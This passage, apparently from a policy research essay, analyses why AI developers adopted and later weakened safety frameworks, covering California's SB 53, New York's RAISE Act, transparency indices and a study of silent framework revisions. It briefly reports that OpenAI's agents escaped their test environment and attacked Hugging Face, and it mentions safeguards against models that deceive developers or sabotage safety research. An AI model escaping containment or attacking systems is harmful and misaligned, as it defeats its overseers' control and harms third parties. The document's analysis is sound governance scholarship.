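Finnemore and Sikkink limited their paper to norms for the behaviour of states. Following a costly norm can put a company out of business, but it rarely ends a state. There is also no world government to punish states, so a state that accepts a norm before any treaty exists is not simply preparing for enforcement. California can fine an AI developer, so a developer that sees a law coming has good reason to meet the requirements early. From outside, early compliance by several developers could look just like a norm cascade.

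Finnemore and Sikkink, however, thought that norms also matter where laws can be enforced. They drew on legal scholars at the University of Chicago who argued that even a state with courts and police must understand social norms to make successful laws. The motives in the life cycle also apply fairly well to companies, which need a good reputation with customers, regulators and the researchers they want to hire. The evidence for esteem as a motive came from experiments on individuals, so it may apply better to a company run by a few founders than to a country of millions.

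In a later essay on norms for cyberspace, Finnemore wrote that actors feel pressure to conform from groups they identify with. Many Western states, for example, feel more pressure from a UN expert group than from the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Companies also have peers, and similar pressure might explain why safety frameworks spread among American developers but not Chinese ones, although the two groups also face different laws.

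Companies can be norm entrepreneurs. In *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, Hurel and Lobato studied Microsoft, which in February 2017 called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilian use of the internet from attacks by governments. The company set up a diplomacy team and took its proposals to the United Nations and the Red Cross. Earlier research had found that corporate norm entrepreneurs usually change their own conduct first and hope other companies will imitate them, but Microsoft also tried to change the conduct of states.

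According to research that Hurel and Lobato review, companies may promote norms for ethical reasons or for strategic ones, such as avoiding regulation. Microsoft had a commercial reason for its campaign, since attacks by states made it more expensive to protect its customers. After Microsoft published a paper on norms in 2015, some government officials were suspicious and asked why the company had concentrated on the behaviour of states, according to War on the Rocks.

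Anthropic first adopted a policy for itself that others could copy, as companies usually do, and later lobbied legislators. Unlike Microsoft's proposed convention, the laws Anthropic supported bind the company promoting them. This makes its support more credible, but only insofar as the laws require something Anthropic would not have done anyway.

The life cycle can therefore apply to companies. Whether it explains their behaviour better than other theories do depends on where the predictions differ.

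### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, asked why so many countries adopted free markets and elections in the late twentieth century. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. A norm cascade would produce the same curve, so we cannot identify the cause from its shape alone.

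The null hypothesis is that each government decides independently of the others. Policies "diffuse" only if one government's earlier decisions systematically affect another's later ones, which can happen in four ways.

**Coercion** means that a powerful actor changes a weaker one's incentives, for example by attaching conditions to a loan. To show coercion, a researcher must identify the powerful actor, establish that it wanted the policy, and find that those who depended most on that actor were the most likely to adopt the policy. In AI, coercion would mean developers adopting a safeguard because a government could shut them out of a market.

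**Competition** spreads policies between equals. For example, a country cuts taxes on investors because a rival for the same investors has done so. The test is whether countries adopt a policy after their direct competitors do, not whether they are generally open to trade. One study in the same collection found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties after their main competitors had, but found no sign that they were copying countries with the same language or colonial history. A developer might similarly publish a framework because a rival is using one to win business customers.

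**Learning** means that evidence from earlier adopters changes someone's beliefs. It should lead people to copy policies that worked and reject those that failed. But a safeguard against rare catastrophes produces little evidence of whether it works. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that frameworks prevent serious accidents. If they do, the chance of a year without an accident is 90%, and if they don't, it is 85%. After one year without an accident, the company should raise its estimate to 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.85), or about 41%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the companies that adopted frameworks by early 2025 could hardly have learned from others that frameworks work, though they could have learned that publishing one placed little burden on a company.

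**Emulation** means copying what respected peers or experts consider appropriate, without good evidence that it works. Many poor countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights that they could not afford to provide. Emulation is the closest of the four mechanisms to the norm life cycle, though Simmons and colleagues admit that the mechanisms are not sharply distinct. A government may take the International Monetary Fund's advice because it needs the Fund's money, because it respects the Fund's economists, or for both reasons.

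### Why organizations grow alike

In a related theory, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, that rational managers make their organizations more alike even as they try to change them. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes how Powell had noticed colourfully dressed students dashing into campus bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes.

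DiMaggio and Powell distinguish three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organization depends on. Mimetic pressure leads managers to imitate other organizations when they are unsure what to do. *Mimetic Processes* (1989) adds that managers are especially likely to copy organizations they think are more successful, whether or not this makes their own organization more efficient. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards and take them from one employer to the next.

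Much of this is compatible with the life cycle. Finnemore and Sikkink cite DiMaggio and Powell on professions, and they report an argument that norms spread more easily when successful states hold them. The organizational theory predicts more precisely who copies whom. If AI safety researchers carry norms between companies, companies that hire more of these researchers should adopt frameworks earlier, even if no campaigner has lobbied their managers.

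### European rules and incumbent companies

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe without any treaty. A company that wants European customers must follow EU rules. If making a separate version for Europe costs more than following those rules everywhere, the company applies them worldwide. It may then ask its own government for similar rules, so that competitors at home face the same costs.

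AI safeguards fit this theory only in part. Training a separate, safer model for Europe would be expensive, so protections built into a model may well spread. Developers can more easily vary their documents by market. The EU's code of practice, for example, lets a developer withhold its full framework from the public.

Economists also explain that a company might welcome regulation because it puts competitors at a disadvantage. Many compliance costs are roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If an annual audit costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in sales spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a company with $500 million in sales spends 0.4%. An established company may support the audit because it hurts smaller rivals more. It may also favour a rule that matches its existing practice, since only its competitors would then have to change.

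The explanations differ in their predictions about adoption and lobbying:

| Explanation | Who adopts first | Timing | Wording | Who lobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Those whom campaigners persuade | Faster after a critical mass, even without a law | No firm prediction | Campaigners for the rule |
| Coercion | Those most dependent on a powerful actor | After a threat or deadline | Whatever that actor demands | Weaker parties against |
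| Competition | Direct rivals of an early adopter | Soon after the rival | Features that customers notice | Adopters, for equal costs |
| Learning | Those who know the earlier results | After results appear | Only the parts that worked | Depends on the results |
| Emulation or mimetic pressure | Those unsure what to do | After a prominent peer | Close copying, useful or not | No firm prediction |
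| Normative pressure | Employers of the profession | As trained staff spread | Shared technical vocabulary | Professionals for the rule |
| Brussels Effect | Companies with many European customers | Around EU deadlines | Close to the EU text | Companies already bound, for similar rules at home |
| Incumbent advantage | Companies that can best afford it | Before or during a fight over a law | Close to incumbents' practice | Incumbents for, smaller rivals against |

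### Who supported and opposed SB 53

The official record of California's SB 53 allows a partial test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than fifty supporters, including trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. Five business groups opposed the bill and four more opposed it unless it was amended, but no frontier developer is listed as an opponent under its own name. Some of these positions may have been out of date, since the latest amendments were less than a week old.

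The other developers' silence does not prove that they were content with the safety law, because trade associations commonly speak for their members. They may have thought it embarrassing to oppose it openly, which would fit the life cycle's account of a norm that has taken hold. They may also have found it cheaper to let an association oppose it for them.

In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It argued that companies might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". The letter could have come from a norm entrepreneur trying to make a practice permanent, or from a company that wanted its rivals to bear costs it was already paying.

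Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for smaller companies. If it mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals, it would be expected to ask legislators to cover them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which opposed the bill unless amended, objected to its focus on large developers. They argued that a small company could also build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Governor Newsom's working group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, so the argument was serious, whatever the groups' motives. Still, their request would have put more duties on small developers than Anthropic's position did.

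This counts against the simplest version of the incumbent account. A subtler version is still possible, in which Anthropic may have wanted to bind large competitors that might abandon their voluntary policies. That motive is hard to distinguish from a sincere wish to keep those policies in place.

The Brussels Effect is a weaker explanation. The committee named the EU's AI Act as one of three inspirations for the bill, along with SB 1047 and the working group's report. But California set its computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's, and twelve companies had published frameworks before the EU's code of practice was finished. Some of them may have been preparing for the AI Act, which was already law, but Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the EU had a text on frameworks.

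### What the opponents won

Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably "to address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. Besides deleting the audits, reducing the penalties and raising the revenue threshold, they made these changes:

- They limited some kinds of "critical safety incident" to events that cause actual harm.
- They moved risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public documents to confidential summaries for the state.
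- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers and auditors are not covered.
- They excluded several risks, including those from information already available elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.
- They barred local governments from regulating frontier models themselves.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. State officials thought the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, but a broader definition of an incident might have covered it.

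The opponents did not get everything they wanted. In September 2025 the Chamber of Commerce and its allies were still asking for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing any penalty. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

This looks like bargaining rather than the persuasion that Finnemore and Sikkink emphasise at the start of a norm's life. Nothing in the record suggests that campaigners changed the associations' minds. Legislators reduced the cost of the bill, and most of the groups still did not support it. Interest-based theories explain the law's details better, but the life cycle may still explain why legislators wanted a law about frameworks at all.

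### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also protected whistleblowers, including contractors. After industry pressure, the final version cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and left out the whistleblower protections.

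The final text of New York's RAISE Act followed California's SB 53, often word for word. New York's legislators could not have learned from the results of SB 53, because Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act before California's law took effect. The copying could reflect emulation, lobbying by companies that wanted the same rules in both states, or both.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, even though it required the yearly audits that opponents had removed from SB 53. This is hard to explain if the companies only wanted regulation to be as light as possible. They may have believed in audits, expected to afford them more easily than their rivals, or hoped to influence a federal law, which is the aim of OpenAI's "reverse federalism".

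Anthropic's own plans for Congress are harder to interpret. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating there. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

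Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in June for a power to block models. The draft kept that power but made it difficult to use. A company that expected regulation might write such a bill to head off a stricter one, but so might a committed norm entrepreneur if nothing stronger could pass. Anthropic's wish for a national law was not new, since it had told California's legislators that it preferred federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones.

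### Persuasion or expected regulation

Twelve published frameworks are too few to tell eight explanations apart. Most companies published around the deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit. Pressure from governments, imitation of the early adopters and a wish to keep a promise would explain that timing equally well.

Changes in the outlook for regulation provide a better test. If companies were publishing frameworks mainly because they expected American laws, adoption should have slowed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump rescinded Biden's order. But at least seven companies published frameworks in early 2025. This is some evidence that expected American regulation wasn't the main cause, though companies also faced the Seoul deadline in those months and EU duties that were due to start that August.

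Frontier developers just below California's revenue threshold offer another comparison. If they publish a framework anyway and have no plans to grow past the threshold, they probably have a reason other than the law. So few companies train frontier models that researchers could only compare individual cases, not run a statistical test.

The most direct evidence of why companies adopted safety frameworks would be what their managers wrote to one another beforehand. Memos about dangerous capabilities would suggest that managers were persuaded of the risks, memos about what other developers would think would suggest that they wanted esteem, and memos about pending bills would suggest that they expected regulation. Companies rarely publish such documents, but a court can order them to hand some over, and California's suit against OpenAI might make a few public.

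## Internalization, dispute and retreat

In the last stage of the norm life cycle, internalization, people follow a norm out of habit. A published model card or safety framework is weak evidence of internalization, since a developer may also publish one because a law requires it or to look responsible without changing how its staff work.

### How to tell habit from compliance

These motives lead to different behaviour where the law requires nothing. A developer that took model cards for granted would write one even for a model just below SB 53's computing threshold, and would include error rates for different groups if users needed them, while a developer that was only obeying the law would do neither.

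A developer can also publish a card for every model, on time, and leave the sections on testing and limitations almost empty. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" to describe how organisations maintain a formal structure for outsiders while their daily work goes on separately.

| Situation | Practice taken for granted | Legal compliance only | Form without substance |
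|---|---|---|---|
| The law does not cover a model | Publishes a card anyway | Publishes nothing | Publishes a thin card if outsiders would notice its absence |
| Users need facts the law does not list | Includes them | Omits them | Omits them or stays vague |
| A document is late | Treats this as a mistake and fixes it | Argues about the deadline | Publishes something short |
| Legislators repeal the law | Carries on | Stops | Carries on while it is cheap |

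Repeal would be the most revealing of these situations. Trump's cancellation of Biden's reporting duty was close to a repeal, but developers had sent those reports to the government, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developers kept reporting voluntarily. Missing and late documents are easier to observe.

### Excuses for missing and late documents

In the spring and summer of 2025, no law in force required developers to publish a card for a frontier model, so their statements about missing cards are fairly good evidence of what they thought others expected.

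Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card only some weeks later. Google explained that the first version was an experimental release. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

Neither company argued that developers have no duty to publish cards. Google's excuse implied that finished products need one, and OpenAI's that frontier models do. A norm therefore existed by Finnemore and Sikkink's justification test. But both excuses narrowed it. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro during the weeks it had no card, and a developer that can call any release "experimental" can decide for itself when its duty begins.

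xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This was a defence of its testing, not of its silence about the results. xAI published a model card in August. The criticism may have prompted it, or xAI may have been planning to publish anyway.

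None of these companies treated publishing model cards as routine. A company that did would have one ready at launch, as it would its terms of service.

After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the excuses turned into legal defences, as in OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, at that rating, OpenAI's own framework promised safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safety report released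 with the model had clarified it.

That defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It also clarified the rule in the same report in which it applied the rule to a new product. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode wrote that the original text did not look ambiguous to him.

A second dispute began in September. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to assign every new model a tier from one to three for each risk. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6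 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. It said the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations. But SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The Midas Project also pointed out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, which OpenAI's escaped agents had made a prominent risk in July. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the law also requires a public summary of the results.

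These replies are weaker evidence about the norm than the excuses of 2025 were, because a company that faces a fine will deny a breach whatever its managers believe. But the replies do show that the argument has shifted from whether a model needs a document to what the developer's own document means.

California has not yet settled either dispute. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office later announced that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws more broadly while it investigated the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

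### What the documents contain

Cases like these become known because a watchdog notices that something is missing. Researchers have also tried to measure what developers include when they do publish.

A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues found many model cards incomplete, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the 32,111 cards it covered were for models far from the frontier. The essay *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* concludes from the study that a familiar format does not guarantee useful information. The incomplete cards are consistent with decoupling, but a simpler explanation is that hobbyists who upload small models may never have run the tests listed in Hugging Face's template.

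The largest companies can't use that excuse. Rishi Bommasani and other researchers, many of them at Stanford, have scored these companies since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general model that developers adapt to many uses. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 items of information it makes public. The first round, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was intended to track whether the industry was becoming more open.

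| Round | Companies scored | How researchers obtained the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies submitted reports, or researchers searched for 6 of them | 40 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new method. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 sent reports. In these reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. They were evidently able to disclose more once somebody asked and planned to publish a ranking.

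The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rewrote many of the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the averages of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable. New entrants can't explain all of the fall, because companies already in the index also scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. Harder questions may account for some of these losses, but there was also real retreat. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

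Five of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. All five landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. A norm that worked this way would set a minimum without encouraging companies to exceed it. IBM's score of 95 showed that much more disclosure was possible.

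Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code works. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, and the code's main documents go to the AI Office and business customers, so an index of public information cannot include them. The same confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to measure compliance directly.

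*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally break training-data disclosure laws, because the penalty could cost them less than the copyright or privacy claims that disclosure could invite. Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion, equal to the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. A developer might therefore agree that it should disclose its training data and still publish as little as it can.

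### How companies revise their promises

A developer can also keep publishing its framework while weakening the commitments in it. To measure this, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 separate commitments.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. This definition includes replacing "we will" with "we may" but excludes spelling corrections. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change.

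For eight of the pairs the company had published such an account. They contained 392 material changes:

- The accounts identified 140 of them (36%), including the direction of the change.
- They mentioned the general subject of another 134 (34%), but not what had happened to the commitment.
- They did not mention the remaining 118 (30%) at all.

On a strict definition, 64% of the changes were silent, and on a lenient one, 30%. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, had referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", which removed both the number and the comparison period. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

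Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230, or 75%. They also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, those 230 make up slightly less than half of the total. The typical framework grew longer while its older commitments became weaker. Exceptions included a Google DeepMind revision that strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta's revision, which added 57.

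Some revisions allowed a company to take its competitors into account. OpenAI's second version lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections, and OpenAI included this in its list of changes. Google DeepMind's third version lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. OpenAI also replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its discretion, but did not mention this in any of the twelve items on its list.

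Zhu's figures deserve some caution. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did the initial coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu alone settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the texts independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, although the results do not make it look good. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but less well on whether a company had announced the change, so the finding about the direction of change is more reliable than the exact rate of unannounced changes.

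### Anthropic and the promise to pause

The most disputed revision is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The strictest part of the first version, from 2023, was a commitment to pause the training of larger models, delay their release, or both, if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic had already softened the promise once, in the policy's second version, by replacing a sentence about pausing with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Version 3.0 then removed the commitments to pause unilaterally and separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it recommended to the industry. It also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in certain security situations.

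In its announcement, Anthropic said it preferred to acknowledge the difficulties openly and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. It wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". The usual argument for such a change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the rivals will build the dangerous models anyway, and the careful developer will have less money and influence to make them safer. Anthropic could add that a promise nobody expects it to keep gives the public false reassurance.

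A critic could reply that a promise to stop only matters when stopping would hurt the company. A company that withdraws the promise before then has never let it affect a decision. The change is also somewhat at odds with the Seoul commitments, which did not depend on what competitors did.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

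Finnemore and Sikkink treat public disapproval as evidence of a norm, but it isn't obvious which norm these people were defending. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and presumably did not want Anthropic to pause. They could all object to saying one thing and doing another, so the statement is better evidence of a norm against hypocrisy than of one in favour of pausing.

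Disapproval of this kind falls hardest on companies that made a promise, and it may also fall harder on those that announce a retreat. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its pause commitments and met a public protest, whereas the earlier softening had not been announced. A manager at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to promise little and revise quietly.

### What SB 53 does about retreat

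California's 30-day rule makes it harder for a large developer to revise its framework quietly, because the developer must publish and justify any "material modification." According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must also explain what would lead the company to update it, and the ban on misleading statements covers a large developer's statements about following its framework.

None of this determines what a developer must promise in its framework. A developer can raise a threshold or delete a safeguard, publish an honest explanation such as "our competitors have not adopted this measure", and remain within the law. No official has to approve the change or find the reason convincing. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has choices to make, including how detailed frameworks should be.

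The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves a gap. A company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rule on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would meet the deadline, but the public would learn of the new rule three weeks after the release. A court might decide that the published version bound the company until the company replaced it, but the statute is not explicit on this point. It also does not define "material modification".

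Zhu's main objection is that companies can justify changing a framework without listing what changed. A company that replaced "will" with "may" in ten places could say only that it had made the framework more flexible. The EU's code goes slightly further by requiring signatories to give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a record of how and why the framework changed, but a general description may satisfy that requirement too. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

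Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy, for example, ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Anthropic has published redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit, for five other revisions of the policy but not for this one, which is the largest.

SB 53 has so far had no visible effect on silence. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. The sample is too small to show that silence increased, but there is no sign that it fell. xAI weakened 24 commitments when it revised its framework between December 2025 and June 2026, and it published no explanation that Zhu could find. If SB 53 applied to that document, xAI had to publish a justification. Zhu does not allege a violation, and xAI may maintain a separate framework for California.

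Companies can also weaken the rule by leaving promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has two frameworks, and it says the older one contains the practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

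### Contestation and resistance

In the life cycle model, norms move in one direction, towards habit. Antje Wiener, a political scientist who developed a theory of contestation, thinks that norms remain open to dispute however widely people accept them, because people with different experiences read the same words differently. A norm may gain legitimacy when the people it affects have a chance to argue about it, so Wiener does not treat such disputes as a sign of failure.

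*Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2020) uses Wiener's theory to revise the last stage of the life cycle. In this version, a norm is internalized when it has formal validity (official texts contain it), social recognition (the relevant group accepts it) and cultural validation (individuals find it right given their own background). Internalization doesn't require automatic compliance, and people may still argue about how the norm applies to a particular case, which García Iommi calls applicatory contestation. The article also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another.

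This vocabulary fits the AI disputes better than the original does. OpenAI's argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about application, since the company accepted that it must follow its framework but disputed what the framework required. Anthropic went further in its revision and questioned whether a developer should pause alone at all. Publishing a framework now has formal validity in California and the EU and considerable recognition among developers. It is much harder to find out whether the staff who write the frameworks think they are right. The promise to pause never entered SB 53, and "regression" fairly describes what has happened to it at Anthropic.

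However, the revised definition is harder to test. If a norm can be internalized while people break it and argue about it, observers need another sign of internalization, and personal conviction is difficult to observe. Finnemore and Sikkink's stricter definition is easier to test because a norm can fail it more easily.

Alan Bloomfield, another scholar of international relations, calls actors who resist new norms "norm antipreneurs". They have an advantage because they defend the existing arrangement and can stop a new rule by blocking it at any one step. The business groups that had audits removed from SB 53 fit this description well.

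Once a rule becomes law, the advantage shifts to its supporters. Anyone who wants to remove SB 53's duties must now persuade a legislature, a court or Congress, and the law's supporters can try to block them. Actors can also change sides. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked legislators to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

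Wiener and Bloomfield developed their ideas mainly from relations between states, and García Iommi tested the revised stage on the prohibition of torture. Applying these theories to AI companies is an analogy that helps describe the disputes, but the theories were not designed to predict which company would give way.

### Drift without disobedience

A developer might also become less safe without disputing any norm. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. They take the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts.

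Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but managers took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The burden of proof gradually reversed, without anyone needing to break a rule or act in bad faith. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but on the night before the Challenger disaster, those who objected had to show that it was unsafe.

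Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift in *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and find each of them in AI companies:

- **Pressure to produce.** Competition makes safety work look like delay.
- **False assurance.** A release without a disaster becomes an argument for the next release.
- **Structural secrecy.** Specialised teams and layers of management stop warnings from reaching those who decide.
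- **Weak outside oversight.** Developers write, run and enforce most of their own tests, as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work for their regulator.

Some evidence supports this. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Experts also move between companies and those who oversee them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Another co-writer of the report has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, so regulators benefit from this movement too.

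Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is conceptual and does not prove that drift is happening in AI companies. They chose three organisations that failed, so their cases cannot show how often organisations with the same pressures avoid disaster. AI companies also employ many people who write about these dangers, which was less true of NASA or Boeing. A weaker framework might also reflect learning, since a developer could drop a safeguard after discovering that it does nothing.

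Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from drift by looking at what happens before each revision. If companies are learning, revisions should come after new safety findings. If they are drifting, revisions should come after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and clauses that let companies match their competitors should become more entrenched.

Zhu's data, which do come from AI companies, match part of the second prediction. Most changes to old commitments weakened them, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses about competitors. But Anthropic's removal of its pause commitments is a poor example of drift in Vaughan's sense, because NASA's managers believed they were still meeting their standard, while Anthropic knew it was lowering its own and explained why.

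The unannounced changes are better candidates. On the strict measure, which counts vaguely described changes as unannounced, companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced but only 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks decoupling explains this gap better than structural secrecy does, because ordinary inattention would not favour one direction. The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure, which counts only changes that companies omitted altogether (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings), so it comes mainly from vaguer descriptions of weakenings. Nobody has yet compared the dates of these revisions with the dates of rival launches and new safety findings, but other researchers can now do so because Zhu has published the coded texts.
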